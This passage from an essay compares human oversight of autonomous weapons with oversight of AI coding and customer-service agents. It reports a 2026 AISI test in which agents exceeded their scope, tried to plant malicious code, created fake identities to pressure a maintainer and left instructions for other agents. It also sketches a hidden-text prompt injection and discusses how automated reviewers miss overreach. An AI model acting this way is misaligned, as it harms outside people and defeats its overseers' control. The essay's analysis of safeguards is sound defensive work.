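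The study also sampled 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, which is reassuring for on-the-loop supervision, but that is still about 8,000 calls. Humans were involved in some way in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic's privacy rules prevented it from checking the underlying data by hand. Anthropic also could not see any human review that took place elsewhere in a customer's systems.

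Automated review is now the default on several paid plans, so new users on those plans start with roughly the level of oversight that experienced users had settled on. But they haven't had the hundreds of sessions that taught experienced users to recognize trouble.

### How many agents one person can watch

An engineer who no longer approves each command will probably start a second agent while the first is working. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a way to estimate how far this can go in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). Their measure, fan-out, is the number of robots that one person can keep working effectively. It depends on how long a robot can run unattended and how much attention it then needs:

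fan-out = (unattended time + attention time) / attention time

If an agent can run for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, the fan-out is (10 + 2) / 2 = 6. The engineer spends two minutes with each of six agents in turn. By the time the sixth is running again, the first has run for ten minutes and needs attention.

The engineer in this schedule has no spare time. If remembering what an agent was doing adds a minute to each visit, the calculation becomes (10 + 3) / 3, or about 4.3, so the engineer can handle four agents instead of six. One agent with a serious problem could also take up half an hour, leaving the others unvisited. The engineer only loses time if the others stop and wait when their ten minutes are up, but is out of the loop if they carry on.

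Fan-out also measures how many agents a person can keep productive, not how many they can stop in time. With six agents, the engineer watches each one for two minutes out of every twelve. A helper that starts deleting records just after the engineer turns away could run for ten minutes and delete 120,000. If the mistake begins at a random point in the cycle, the average wait for the engineer's attention is a little over four minutes, long enough to delete about 50,000 records. Both figures far exceed the 10,000 that the shop can accept. By the stopping test, the engineer can't safely leave even one such agent for ten minutes.

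An alarm allows the engineer to watch more agents, because a program can check all of them continuously. But it must be selective. If 99 of every 100 alarms are false, the engineer will respond more slowly to each and will probably need more than 15 seconds to decide. If two alarms go off at once, the engineer will also have to leave one until later. So the number of agents should depend on how quickly the most dangerous one could do unacceptable damage. An agent that only reads files can run beside many others without adding much to the engineer's job.

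### Why watching makes it harder to take over

In the deletion example, the engineer's reaction times are fixed, but watching can lengthen them. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants worked on a navigation task with an expert system, an early kind of AI program that applied rules to recommend decisions. Some participants kept more control over the decisions than others. Then the system failed, and they had to continue without it.

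People who understood the situation less well took longer to decide what to do after the failure. Those who had left more of the work to the system tended to understand it less well. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because these participants had shifted from actively processing information to passively receiving it, so they saw what was happening but didn't work out what it meant.

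Their name for the problem uses "out of the loop" in a psychological sense rather than the military one. Someone who is on the loop by the military definition may be out of it in this sense. If the effect raised the engineer's decision time from 15 to 30 seconds, the helper would delete 19,000 records instead of 16,000.

Stopping the agent is also only part of the engineer's job. Suppose the engineer halts it while the website is reading some tables from the new server and others from the old. The engineer then has to find out which tables have moved, whether customers have placed orders in the meantime, and whether it is safer to finish or go back. Having only watched 80 commands scroll past, the engineer might need an hour to do this, with the website down. Engineers who had copied the tables themselves would already know most of it.

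Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents recreate the problem Endsley described. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than a person can review them, so its supervisor takes shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, may assume that the agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it has passed its tests. Supervisors also get less practice as agents need help less often. Mitchell and colleagues trace this to what Lisanne Bainbridge called the "irony of automation" in 1983, in which a more capable system leaves its operator less prepared for its failures.

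They also make the stronger claim that long use of AI weakens the skills that supervision requires, but the evidence for this is thinner. Their position paper draws on other people's research, some of it on quite different activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Endsley and Kiris measured what happened when a system failed during an experiment, which is good evidence for a loss of awareness but can't show a loss of skill over months or years.

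A developer can become better at spotting an agent's habitual mistakes while becoming worse at fixing the code without it. So Anthropic's usage figures, which show that experienced users interrupt more often, don't necessarily count against the stronger claim. An experiment could measure the two skills separately by planting a fault late in a long task. It would compare how quickly people who had only watched and people who had done part of the work found the fault, and how quickly they repaired the damage.

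Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build pauses into agents, along with displays that help a supervisor catch up on what has happened. They ask employers to rotate supervisors, teach them to recognize fatigue and keep them practicing the underlying work. For the database job, the engineer might copy the first two tables by hand before handing over the other ten. The agent could then stop after every third table and wait for the engineer to choose the next one, while a separate program lists which tables are on which server. This would add perhaps a quarter of an hour to the move, and the engineer would know where each table was if they had to stop the agent halfway.

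## Out of the loop: limits set before the agent starts

Suppose the engineer goes home and lets the agent copy tables to the new server overnight. Nobody will approve or watch its commands, so the safeguards for the customer records have to be in place before the engineer leaves. A military has the same problem when it sends a weapon somewhere radio signals can't reach. People have to make the important judgments earlier, when they decide whether to build the weapon, how to test it, and where and when to launch it.

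### The senior review

Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review and approve an autonomous weapon twice, unless it qualifies for an exemption. They must approve it before formal development and again before fielding, which means putting it into operational use. The first approval must come from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US military officer. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

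Before development, the officials can judge only the design. They verify that it will let commanders and operators exercise judgment, and that its method of choosing targets accounts for the risk to people and things that are not targets. The design must also meet the directive's limits on time and area. A weapon that is about to exceed those limits but has lost contact with its operator can't ask for input, so it must end the engagement. The developers also need a testing plan and a preliminary legal review.

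The tests must be realistic and include "adaptive adversaries," opponents who change their methods in response to the weapon. Testers also look for behavior that nobody designed or expected. If developers change the software after the first operational tests, they must check that the change hasn't weakened any critical safety feature.

Before fielding, the officials need results instead of plans. They verify that testers assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, that operators are adequately trained in its limits, and that developers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail. Lawyers must have finished reviewing whether forces could use the weapon lawfully. The United States has conducted such legal reviews since 1974 (Wood and Hamilton, *Winning by the Rules*,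 2026). They are separate from the senior review and the testing, though all three draw on the same evidence.

An approval covers only the weapon as officials reviewed it. If its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" later, the weapon needs both approvals again. The directive doesn't define "substantially," and a working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review only when asked, so a program office that wants to avoid delay has some room to call a change minor.

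The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers the senior approvals and their checklist. The directive sets out its testing and legal rules separately, so on a plain reading they still apply to a weapon with a waiver.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well any of this works because the Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through the review, as DefenseScoop notes. Just Security found no reports of the US military deploying an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but also no official statement that it hasn't. The review is therefore more useful to the shop as a list of things to check than as evidence that checking them is enough.

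### Harpy, Kargu-2 and V2U

Weapons that search for their own targets differ in how much their operators can know before launch about what they will hit. The Israeli Harpy launches from a ground vehicle, circles over a large area for hours and dives on transmitting enemy radars. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, describes the launch as the last human decision. The crew doesn't pick the radar, but it knows that the weapon will look for a radar signal and roughly where. The signal can't show who is standing next to the transmitter, so the crew has to consider before launch who might be there.

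Harpy's manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, told Saxon in 2015 that "there is always a man-in-the-loop in all target acquisition processes," but its promotional material described the Harpy as operating autonomously, including when it detects and engages radars. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the company counted the person who launches the weapon as in the loop for everything it does afterward.

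The evidence that the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, has attacked without an operator is weaker than its reputation suggests. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that drones "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down and remotely engaged retreating forces and supply convoys in 2020. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, which it called "fire, forget and find." The passage describes how the weapons were programmed but doesn't identify any strike that a Kargu-2 carried out without an operator.

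Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported that the manufacturer, STM, denied the drone had attacked autonomously. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an operator has to press a button, according to EurAsian Times. STM had an obvious interest in denying the report, and its own use of the word "autonomous" is unclear. It later promoted a version of the Kargu that homes in on radio signals as "fully autonomous," while describing a test in which the drone dived on its target under an operator's control.

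Russia's V2U reportedly also chooses its own targets, but it has a harder recognition task than the Harpy. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), Ukrainian military intelligence believes the drone can navigate despite jamming by comparing its camera's view with stored images. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has inspected recovered V2Us, said in May 2025 that Russia was launching as many as 30 to 50 a day.

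Beskrestnov also reported that seven V2U drones attacked a village in the Kharkiv region that month, after apparently detecting vehicles at a parcel depot and people at a nearby market. Long War Journal suggests that the AI may have failed to tell civilian targets from military ones, or that its programmers may have chosen to include civilian vehicles because Ukrainian troops often use them. An operator can also fly the V2U over a mobile network, so a person may have chosen the targets. The account comes from one side of the war. If it is right, whoever launched the drones relied on image recognition to identify targets in a village street, so their decision to launch could be no better than the testing of that recognition.

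### Standing limits for an agent

The shop can make its own decisions in advance by setting standing limits. Most of these limits correspond to part of the senior review or to a physical limit of a weapon.

| For a weapon | For an agent | In the overnight database job |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic testing | Isolated environment | Rehearse on a copy of the database, cut off from the live one |
| Limit of area | Restricted network access | Reach only the old and new servers |
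| Care for things that are not targets | Narrow credentials | Read the old tables and write the new ones, but delete nothing on the old server |
| Limit of time | Expiry time | Access ends at 6 a.m. |
| Size of the magazine | Spending cap | Rent no more than $40 of server time |
| Approval before development and again before fielding | Staged release | Move one unimportant table first, then the rest |

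A sandbox, or isolated environment, stops the agent's commands from reaching other systems. During the rehearsal, the engineer can plant problems, such as a full disk or two tables with nearly the same name, and see how the agent handles them. For the real job, the engineer should list the addresses the agent may reach, since nobody could list every address it should avoid.

A credential is a password or digital key that gives software access to an account. Narrow credentials provide most of the protection in this example. An agent that can only read the old server can't delete live records from it, however fast it runs. The engineer can delete the old tables the next day.

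An expiry time limits how long an agent can act, roughly as fuel limits a drone's flight. Access may run out halfway through a step, so the engineer has to consider what state that would leave things in. Copying can safely stop at any point because the website still reads from the old server. Switching the website to the new server can't be safely interrupted, so it doesn't belong in the overnight job.

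A spending cap is more important for the shop's refund agent. If the payment system limits refunds made without approval to $1,500 a night across all customers, that is the most the shop can lose on them in a night, whether the agent has misread the policy or is following a thief's instructions. The limit holds even if nobody notices the problem in time to halt the agent. The payment system must keep a single total across all copies of the agent, because three copies with separate caps could pay out $4,500.

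The shop could release the agent in stages, starting with 300 refund requests and having an employee check every result. Even if the agent makes no mistakes, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate it would make about 100 mistakes in the next 10,000 requests, so the shop should increase the number of requests gradually and keep the cap.

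These limits work only if something other than the model enforces them. Lemkin told Replit's agent to make no changes, but nothing outside the model enforced that instruction, and the agent broke it.

### The July 2026 test with live internet access

A search area on a map is fairly easy to enforce because the weapon can compare its position with the boundary. Even if its navigation fails, it can't fly beyond its range, which Beskrestnov has put at 40 to 80 kilometers for the battery-powered V2U. Connected software has no such physical limit. An agent allowed to download a program from a website may also be able to use that site to send messages to strangers.

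The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran into this problem in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of how well agents could solve a security challenge inside a simulated network, which AISI ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so the agents differed from the versions that the public can use.

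In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who approves changes, into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions, but said that in several cases the outcome had depended on people's vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier.

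The activity began on July 25. AISI noticed it on the morning of July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. By the stopping-time test, they decided and halted quickly but took up to three days to notice the activity, because nobody had built monitoring for the evaluation itself.

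The sandbox around AISI's other systems held, and no agent tried to break out of it. The boundary between the simulated network and the public internet failed, because it was mostly an assumption about what the task included. AISI had not told the agents to stay off the internet or to avoid deceiving people, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

In its August report, AISI could not yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test. If the agent thought the maintainer was part of the test, an instruction not to deceive real people might not have stopped it. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic has called Mythos 5's behavior severe.

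The task itself may also have contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going outside the intended scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models toward breaking the rules, but agents also did so in some runs where they had everything they needed. The shop could make the same mistake by telling an agent to "clear the old server" when it can't delete anything. The overnight instruction should match the agent's credentials by telling it to copy the twelve tables, compare them and stop.

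The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI had isolated the agents from its own systems, but they could still affect each other through the internet.

AISI has since decided to justify each grant of internet access instead of allowing it by default, and to add detailed network controls and live monitoring. It now argues that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries." These are sensible conclusions, but a list of permitted sites would not be enough if agents could download tools and also post messages on one of them. The shop could prevent this by keeping local copies of the tools its agent needs, or by routing the agent's traffic through a program that allows downloads and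 blocks posts.

A boundary can also fail if someone configures it wrongly. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a configuration error in another company's test environment had let the models reach the internet. Before leaving for the night, the engineer should try to open a forbidden address from inside the agent's environment and confirm that it fails.

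### When the model or the task changes

AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and concluded that it had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. The directive's rule on repeating the review is meant to prevent such mistakes. The rule is harder to follow for an agent, because a provider may replace the model, a tool may gain new functions, and an engineer may add a credential for one afternoon's work.

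Changing only the model can greatly change how often agents exceed their scope. In AISI's test, they did so in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. Some agents used what earlier ones had left behind, so these figures are not reliable failure rates. Still, someone who had tested the setup with only the other five models could have concluded that it was safe. Anthropic also found Mythos 5 to be an outlier on tests of recklessness and willingness to probe boundaries, and could not trace the model's biased reasoning to a single cause in its training.

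Weapons that use machine learning are starting to have the same problem. Their users want to retrain them on new battlefield data, but according to Wood and Hamilton, the required testing can take longer than building the next version. Even a small change to the training data can alter a model's behavior in ways that are hard to understand. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense companies, so that review happens during development instead of starting at the end.

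The shop could likewise keep 200 past refund requests, including some known frauds, and run its refund agent on them whenever the model, its tools or the refund policy changes. If the provider allows it, the shop should keep using the old version of the model until the new one has passed. If the provider changes the model without notice, the shop can run the test every night.

This works because the refund agent has a definite job. Testers of a Harpy also know what it is for, and the directive's review depends on a weapon having intended missions, targets and environments. A general-purpose agent may move a database on Monday and book a courier on Tuesday, and nobody can test it on every task its users might give it. Its owner has to rely more on limits that apply to every task, such as having no access to live customer records and no way to make payments. If a task needs more access, the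 owner can grant it for that task and remove it afterward.

### Decoys and prompt injection

The directive requires testing against an enemy's countermeasures and lists decoys among the possible causes of failure. For example, a cheap transmitter that imitates a radar might draw a Harpy away from the real one. The Harpy would hit the wrong object, but its task would still be the one its crew set.

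Prompt injection can replace an agent's assigned task with someone else's. For example, a customer might write to a shop about a kettle and include a line in white text on a white background, telling the refund agent to send the last hundred orders to a certain address. An agent that obeys is stealing data for someone else, not just handling a refund badly. This can happen because the model receives both the shop's policy and the customer's message as text, and has to work out which parts are instructions it should follow.

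A closer military comparison is an enemy who breaks into a weapon's software and reprograms it. The directive also lists cyberattacks as a cause of failure and requires protection against tampering. But that enemy has to get past the weapon's defenses, while anyone can reach the refund agent by writing to customer service. The attacker may also be another agent. In AISI's test, one agent tried to leave malicious instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them.

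Injection is also harder to test for than decoys. An enemy has to build and place decoys, and testers can try the weapon against the kinds they expect. Someone attacking the refund agent can send dozens of differently worded messages with almost no effort, so the agent may resist every example in the shop's tests and still obey a message worded in a new way.

The shop should therefore assume that its agent will sometimes follow a stranger's instructions, and consider what the agent's credentials would then let it do. The cap limits the loss from refunds but doesn't protect the data in customers' orders. If the agent can read every customer's orders and answer emails, it could send a stranger other customers' data in an ordinary reply, using only the access it has for its work. This is another reason to limit the agent to the orders of the customer who is writing. If a task requires an agent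 to read both strangers' messages and other people's private records, a person should approve anything it sends.

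## When another AI system gives the approval

While the engineer is at home, nobody can answer permission prompts from the overnight database job, but a second AI system could take the engineer's place and check each command before it runs. The three loop terms don't describe this arrangement well. People are out of the loop because no person approves or watches the commands, but "out of the loop" also describes an agent whose commands nothing checks.

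Claude Code's auto mode works this way. Anthropic released it as a preview for team customers on March 24, 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), and on August 14 made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers at first had to switch it on, which gave their administrators time to review the change. According to Anthropic's release notes, since September 28 sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor have started in auto mode on every plan unless someone has set another mode.

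Organizations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start in manual mode, and any enterprise administrator can turn auto mode off. Anthropic's other apps are on a separate schedule, and in October the company promised to email enterprise administrators before changing the default in those apps.

### What passes and what goes to review

Auto mode lets Claude read and search the project's files without review, because doing so changes nothing. It also lets Claude edit files inside the project, since a developer can inspect those edits later in the project's version history. Most other actions, including running shell commands, making web requests and launching helper agents, go to a reviewing model. The model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to lean toward blocking. If it would block the action, it reconsiders, this time reasoning step by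 step.

When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and prompts a person for permission. In March, unattended runs ended at these limits because there was nobody to ask. Under Anthropic's current guide, *Permission modes*, an unattended run now continues without the blocked action, and nobody is called. An engineer who started the database job this way might not learn about twenty blocked commands until morning.

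Also, only the commands that the reviewer blocks count toward the limits, so if it approves a harmful command on the first attempt, the limits don't trigger a call to a human.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

In March, Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees, and the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 percent, or about 40. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized, and it missed 17 percent, or about nine. The quick first stage alone would have missed 6.6 percent of those actions, but it would have blocked 8.5 percent of the ordinary calls. Anthropic accepted more misses to reduce needless blocks.

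A sample of 52 leaves a lot of uncertainty. The standard error, which measures how much the result would typically vary between samples of this size, is

√(0.17 × 0.83 / 52) ≈ 0.052

The usual 95 percent range, about two standard errors either way, is roughly 7 to 27 percent. The Wilson method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives 9 to 30 percent. The reviewer might therefore miss anywhere from one in eleven overreaching actions to almost one in three.

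Even the worse figure is good enough for some purposes. In the earlier example, where an action causes $50,000 of harm once in 10,000 times, a reviewer that misses 30 percent still saves $3.50 per action on average, probably far more than an automated check costs. But Anthropic acknowledges that a developer who reads every command carefully could be worse off with auto mode.

The range accounts only for chance. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so overreach that nobody noticed could not enter the sample. The reviewer has also changed since March. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with invented cases, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen it. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Those attacks were malicious, so the improvement doesn't show how often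 the reviewer now misses ordinary overreach.

False blocks also make it hard to count the reviewer's successes. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10 percent of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the reviewer works. But if the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of calls, a session of 25 calls has about a 10 percent chance of a false block even when the agent does nothing wrong.

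### Mistaking a request for consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes). Claude then tries a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work on the shared copy. The user's request is related to the command but doesn't authorize it. The reviewer also sometimes treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

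The same mistake could happen in the database job. The engineer approved deleting "what is left on the old server," and two payroll tables have since appeared there. Anthropic's reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not their results, so that instructions hidden in a file or web page can't influence it. If the deletion command names all fourteen tables, the reviewer can compare them with any list the engineer wrote. If the command empties the server without naming tables, the reviewer can't see that the payroll tables are there. It should block the command for that reason, but it might take the engineer's approval of the plan as consent.

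Under the current rules, a user who wants to clear a block must name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. One approval normally covers one action. A user can also forbid an action in conversation, for instance by writing "don't push," and the reviewer will block it. But the reviewer has to find that message again at every check, and the message can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. If a prohibition must last all night, the engineer should set a fixed rule that denies the command.

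### The comparison of flagged sessions

In August, Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It studied sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. At that level or above, 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. Manual sessions had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

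The difference may not be due to the reviewer, because users chose their own mode. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, switches off auto mode for work on production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. If many developers do the same, manual sessions include more dangerous work and would show more serious harm even if people reviewed it well.

Some commands in the manual sessions may also have run without review. By June, about half of active terminal users had written rules that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules. Anthropic doesn't say how it handled manual sessions with such rules.

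The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would appear in 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then have the higher rate overall, even though manual mode has the higher rate among flagged sessions. Anthropic doesn't publish the real flagging rates.

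Using a model as the grader could hide the reviewer's most common mistake. If the grader also wrongly infers consent, it will label a harmful action as explicitly requested, and the action won't count toward the 2.4 percent. Anthropic reports no human check of the grades. It could learn more by assigning modes at random and having people grade some of the sessions without knowing which mode each had used. The comparison is consistent with auto mode preventing harm but can't show that it did.

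### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a comparable mode, Auto-review, for its Codex coding agent in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, and a second agent decides whether it may act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. With manual approval, users would have been prompted 720 times.

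In OpenAI's tests, which used synthetic cases, the reviewer caught 90.3 percent of overreaching actions. Anthropic's reviewer caught 83 percent in March, but on real cases, so the figures don't show which reviewer is better.

The two reviewers also work from different information. OpenAI's reviewer sees the results of the agent's tool calls and can make read-only checks of its own, according to *Auto-review*. It could discover the payroll tables on the old server, but instructions hidden in the tool results could also reach it. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

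OpenAI has been more cautious about the default. Its Chinese-language guide to permissions, *权限*, recommends starting with human approval for most tasks, and users of the desktop app have to enable Auto-review in the settings before they can select it.

A test can easily credit the reviewer with the agent's own behavior, as a direct comparison of the two products shows. Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on versions available in July. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without a reviewer, the rates were 0.09 percent on average for the Claude models and 19.03 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the gap came from the agents. Auto-review cut successful attacks by about 70 percent, while Anthropic's reviewer had almost none to prevent.

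### Agents that stop to ask

An agent can also ask a person a question before it acts. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, coding agents pause for a person only when they need context they can't find themselves. A question can resolve the consent problem. If the database agent asks, "The old server also has two payroll tables. Should I delete those too?", the reviewer doesn't have to guess what the engineer meant.

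An agent that is sure of a wrong interpretation won't ask the user to confirm it. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt explicitly relies on them. Someone who switches from manual approval to auto mode may therefore lose some of the agent's questions along with the permission prompts. The engineer can restore the important ones by writing in the task that the agent must ask before deleting anything not on the list.

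A more reliable option is an "ask" rule, which brings up a permission prompt for a chosen command even in auto mode. Anthropic warns that such a rule matches the command's wording, so it may miss the same command written another way. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, similarly doesn't let auto mode approve actions that communicate with other people, such as sending an email. Exceptions like these put a person back in the loop for a few actions while the reviewer handles the rest.

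### Agents that supervise other agents

Automated review is more complicated when the database agent passes work to helpers, because a helper's instructions look like a user's request. Auto mode therefore checks the assignment before the helper starts, while the reviewer can still compare it with what the engineer asked for. The reviewer can refuse the assignment. Once the helper starts, the reviewer checks its commands under the usual rules.

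When the helper finishes, the reviewer checks its work and report in case something the helper read had hijacked it. If the reviewer finds a problem then, it can only attach a warning to the report. The warning may stop the main agent from relying on bad results, but it can't restore a table the helper has deleted.

Other agents watch without approving anything. In October, Anthropic added an optional side agent that follows a session and flags things the user or Claude might miss. It could help engineers notice problems sooner.

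Agents also review finished code before it goes into use. Within OpenAI, an AI reviewer checks every pull request. OpenAI accepted that the reviewer would catch somewhat fewer problems in return for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a defense that raises too many. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a team that tries to minimize human review time without causing more incidents or more reverts, which are changes that developers have to undo. The team can measure incidents and reverts, but those measures miss security holes that nobody has found yet.

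Reviewing the finished code keeps a person involved when agents run for hours. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m., and by 5 a.m. it had produced three pull requests. Zhou was out of the loop while the agent ran commands, but could be in the loop for the decision to use the code. This review works if all the effects of the agent's work are in the pull requests. If the agent had also sent customer data to an outside server, reviewing the code wouldn't have prevented it.

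### Whether the person who wrote the rules is in the loop

Suppose the engineer gives the reviewer a written rule that the agent may delete customer tables once their copies have passed the comparison. At 3 a.m., while the engineer is asleep, the reviewer applies the rule and approves a deletion. The engineer could still claim to have made the decision.

This argument has some merit. Horowitz holds that a commander exercises judgment over a missile even if nobody can overrule it after launch, and the engineer has likewise decided in advance what is acceptable. The engineer may also have thought harder about the rule than a tired person would about a fiftieth approval prompt. The engineer also remains accountable, since Kunsman says of working in auto mode that "you're still responsible for what happens."

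These are reasons to say that the engineer exercised judgment and must answer for the result, but being in the loop requires approving the particular action. Writing a rule about a kind of deletion is more like choosing a model of tank as a target than choosing a particular formation, because the reviewer still has to decide which commands the rule covers. Auto mode's reviewer also reads its rules as ordinary prose, so it has to interpret phrases such as "customer table."

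The engineer may not have written most of the rules either. The defaults come from Anthropic, whose staff have never seen the shop's server. Claude can draft a user's list of trusted systems from the project and recent commands, and the user accepts or discards the whole draft. "Out of the loop, with an automated reviewer" is a more accurate label for the deletion. The engineer is in the loop only for adopting the rules, and exercises little oversight even there if they accept a draft without reading it.

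A human reviewer might also catch mistakes that the agent and an automated reviewer share. Anthropic's reviewer is normally Claude Sonnet 5, with the session's own model as one of the fallbacks, and OpenAI's is itself a Codex agent. Models from the same company have probably learned from similar data and may misread the same things. If the database agent mistakes a table called "orders_old" for a leftover when it holds last year's live orders, a reviewer running on a similar model may make the same mistake.

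The reviewer has a different job from the main agent, which helps. Trębacz and colleagues point out that the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat a boundary as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. People and models can also overlook the same things. Anthropic's 1,053 testers approved nearly all of the dangerous commands that the reviewer allowed.

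Neither company appears to have published how often its agent and reviewer make the same mistake. Anthropic's 17 percent includes some of these errors, since the 52 actions were Claude's own, but it can't include any that people also missed. Since October, Claude Code users have been able to choose the reviewing model. The engineer can therefore avoid using the same model as both agent and reviewer, though another Claude model would still be closely related.

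The program that compares the server with the approved list doesn't have either model's blind spots, but it can't determine whether a table is important.

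## Checking that the stated level is the real one

The levels the shop chose for its refund agent are rules about how people will use it. They don't describe everything the agent can do, or what employees will do once it is running, so a level can be accurate when the manager writes it down and wrong a month later.

### Drift in weapons and in agents

Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as on the loop, but an operator reportedly decides on each attack, which is more human control than the marketing suggests. Just Security attributes this control to both the system's design and standard operating procedure. A commander could remove whatever part depends on procedure without altering the drone. The evidence for the operator's role is also thin, since it comes from Anduril's own chief executive.

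Coding agents tend to drift the other way, toward less oversight. Anthropic reports that as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five percent had allowed any shell command. Another 43 percent had allowed an interpreter such as Python, a program that runs whatever code it receives. Allowing an interpreter is nearly the same as allowing any command, because an agent that may run Python without asking can write a Python script that deletes a table.

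Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5 and 43 percent are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. On the first reading, 48 percent of active users had let the agent run almost anything, and on the second, about 24 percent had.

Claude Code's permission prompts were off from the start in 25 percent of interactive sessions, and 62 percent of users had at some point either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Some of these choices were surely reasonable, for instance in a sandbox that held nothing valuable, and Anthropic published the figures to support its case for automated review. But they show that "Claude Code asks before it acts" is a poor description of the way many people use it. At Gusto, approval fatigue had been pushing engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

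A level can also change without anyone at the shop deciding to change it. Suppose the engineer wrote in July that a person approves each command. That note may have become false when auto mode became the default in August. An administrator can prevent this by locking the mode for the whole organization.

A policy can also miss what people do outside the systems it covers. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026). An engineering lead at a retail bank described a rule requiring a human in the loop for every AI system, but also reported that employees were copying AI-generated content into their work with no record of where it came from.

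### What should justify less oversight

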